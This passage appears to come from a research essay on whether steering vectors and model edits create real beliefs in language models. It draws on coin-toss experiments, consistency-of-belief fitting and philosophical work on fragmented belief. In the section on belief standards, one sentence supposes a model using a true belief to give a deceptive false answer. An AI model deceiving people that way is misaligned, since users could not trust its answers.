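where a is how strongly the answer still depends on the proportion of heads in the old evidence, and S is how strongly it depends on the proportion in the new. For the ideal observer, w equals the number of old tosses.

They then steered models that had a record of tosses in their prompts. The vector was the average difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25%, and they added it once, at the end of the record. It changed the predicted next toss as intended. After sixteen new tosses, this is how much of the original effect remained:

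| Model | Steered | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | At most 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | At most 24% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40% | 29% |

In the two smaller models, a neutral passage of the same length left the steered prediction in place, so the new evidence must have undone it. Li and colleagues propose that the models re-read the text each time instead of keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. No text supports the steered answer, and the record in the prompt contradicts it. This fits the idea that an original belief competes with the steered one, although here the original is in the prompt, not the weights.

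It is unclear why the larger model kept the steered prediction. It is newer, and three quarters of its layers replace attention with a state that the model updates as it reads. Either difference could explain the result. Bigelow and colleagues found a constant shift in log-odds using a vector that stayed on throughout.

The researchers also asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses. This is close to a consequence query, because the answer should change along with the prediction for the next toss. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering in opposite directions changed this estimate by at most half a percentage point, but a written record of 64 tosses barely moved it either. In Qwen3.8-27B, a written record did move the estimate, and steering had about half the effect of the difference between the natural records. Llama's failure to propagate the belief may therefore reflect how the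 model answers the two questions in general, rather than a defect in the steered belief.

Even without steering, the models did not weigh earlier evidence reliably. Across nine models, a record of 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary giving only the counts counted as much as 9 to 151. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, the record and the summary each counted as much as 58 to 67 new tosses. A steered belief that yields too easily to new evidence may be defective, but the right comparison is with how the same model treats the same information in its prompt.

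### One degree of belief behind many answers

In the experiment by Smolin and Wilder, a single degree of belief predicted capable models' answers well. If models stored a separate answer for every kind of question, it should be hard to predict one answer from another. The cases covered whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

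For a decision such as whether to test the patient, they linked the answer to the degree of belief z with the equation

log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z,

where a and b depend on the question. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve them.

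This is evidence against separate storage, but only for beliefs that models form from information in the prompt. It doesn't show how they store facts from training. Smolin and Wilder did not use steering, and they leave open whether a useful prediction of this kind shows that a model really has beliefs.

Their method could still test steering without a probe. A researcher would fit the equations on unsteered answers, steer the model, estimate the new z from its probability reports, and check whether that value predicts its decisions. This would show whether steering changes the model's decisions or only its probability reports about the patient.

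Differences in wording could distort the results of this test. A model should make the same decision whether it is told to test whenever the risk exceeds one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet at 2:1. But weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet, so a steered model may turn one down even though it has the belief.

Beliefs can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A researcher who steers a model and samples only one line of reasoning could mistake this variation for a success or failure of propagation.

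### Must a belief reach its consequences?

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation, of which coherence and use bear most directly on propagation. They support the coherence standard by citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that "beliefs" that fail to cohere with others would not be beliefs. On this view, propagation is part of what makes something a belief.

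All four standards come in degrees, and none requires perfection. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a representation of what is true. Use is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive someone would use a true belief to choose a false answer.

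Philosophers who defend the view that belief is fragmented think that people routinely fail to connect what they know. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who immediately answers "She's the person in 23-H" when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. In another example, adapted from David Lewis, a man treats a London street as running east to west when he arrives on foot and north to south when he arrives by train.

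Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table, which lists the information available to a person in each situation. For a model whose steered belief reaches the river question only when it writes out its steps, the table would be:

| Situation | Where the model places the tower |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the city | Rome |
| Someone asks for the river and wants an immediate answer | Paris |
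| Someone asks for the river and lets the model write out its steps | Rome |

Philosophers disagree about how much of the table a belief requires. Robert Stalnaker holds that someone believes a proposition if any one of their several belief states entails it, and Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge. Elga and Rayo reject this rule for belief. They would ascribe a belief only if the table predicts enough of the actions and reactions that people ordinarily associate with that belief.

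An access table doesn't show why information is unavailable. The table above would look the same whether the model stores the tower's location twice or stores it once and can't look up the river in time. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a similar distinction in people between beliefs divided into separate states and limits on processing. Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that philosophers' common talk of fragments doesn't refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo say that their tables don't describe mental architecture, and they warn that a table with too many narrow rows would only list behaviours.

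### A model that repeats a fact but never reasons from it

A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but can't name the iron tower in Rome resembles Jack, and one such failure is no reason to deny that it has the belief. The comparison with Jack doesn't support attributing the belief to a model that only repeats "Rome", because that model can only state the tower's location, whereas Jack can use what he knows about Beatrice Ogden to deliver a letter addressed to her.

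Fragmented believers must also meet a standard of logical competence. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, allow people to miss distant consequences of their beliefs, but not obvious ones they are attending to. Someone who is considering both "it is sunny and windy" and "it is sunny" shouldn't find the first more likely. People can also combine fragments by thinking. In one example, Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can't immediately see that a complicated sentence is a contradiction, but he works it out by considering its parts one at a time.

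These requirements suggest two further tests for a steered model. The researcher can ask it to judge "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" in the same prompt, and can ask which river the tower is near while letting it write out its steps. A person with a fragmented belief that the tower is in Rome should reject the second sentence and, given time and knowledge of Rome, answer "the Tiber". If the model accepts both sentences and still answers "Seine" after writing that the tower is in Rome, it fails both the standard for fragmented belief and Herrmann and Levinstein's standard.

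Unsteered models sometimes fail such tests too, so the fairest comparison is with facts that the same model learned in ordinary training. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-J failed most chained questions before any edit and did far worse after a ROME edit. Someone who thinks beliefs can be fragmented could accept the failures before editing as typical of a limited thinker. But the drop after editing shows that the edited facts did not work like the model's other knowledge, whether or not that knowledge counts as belief.
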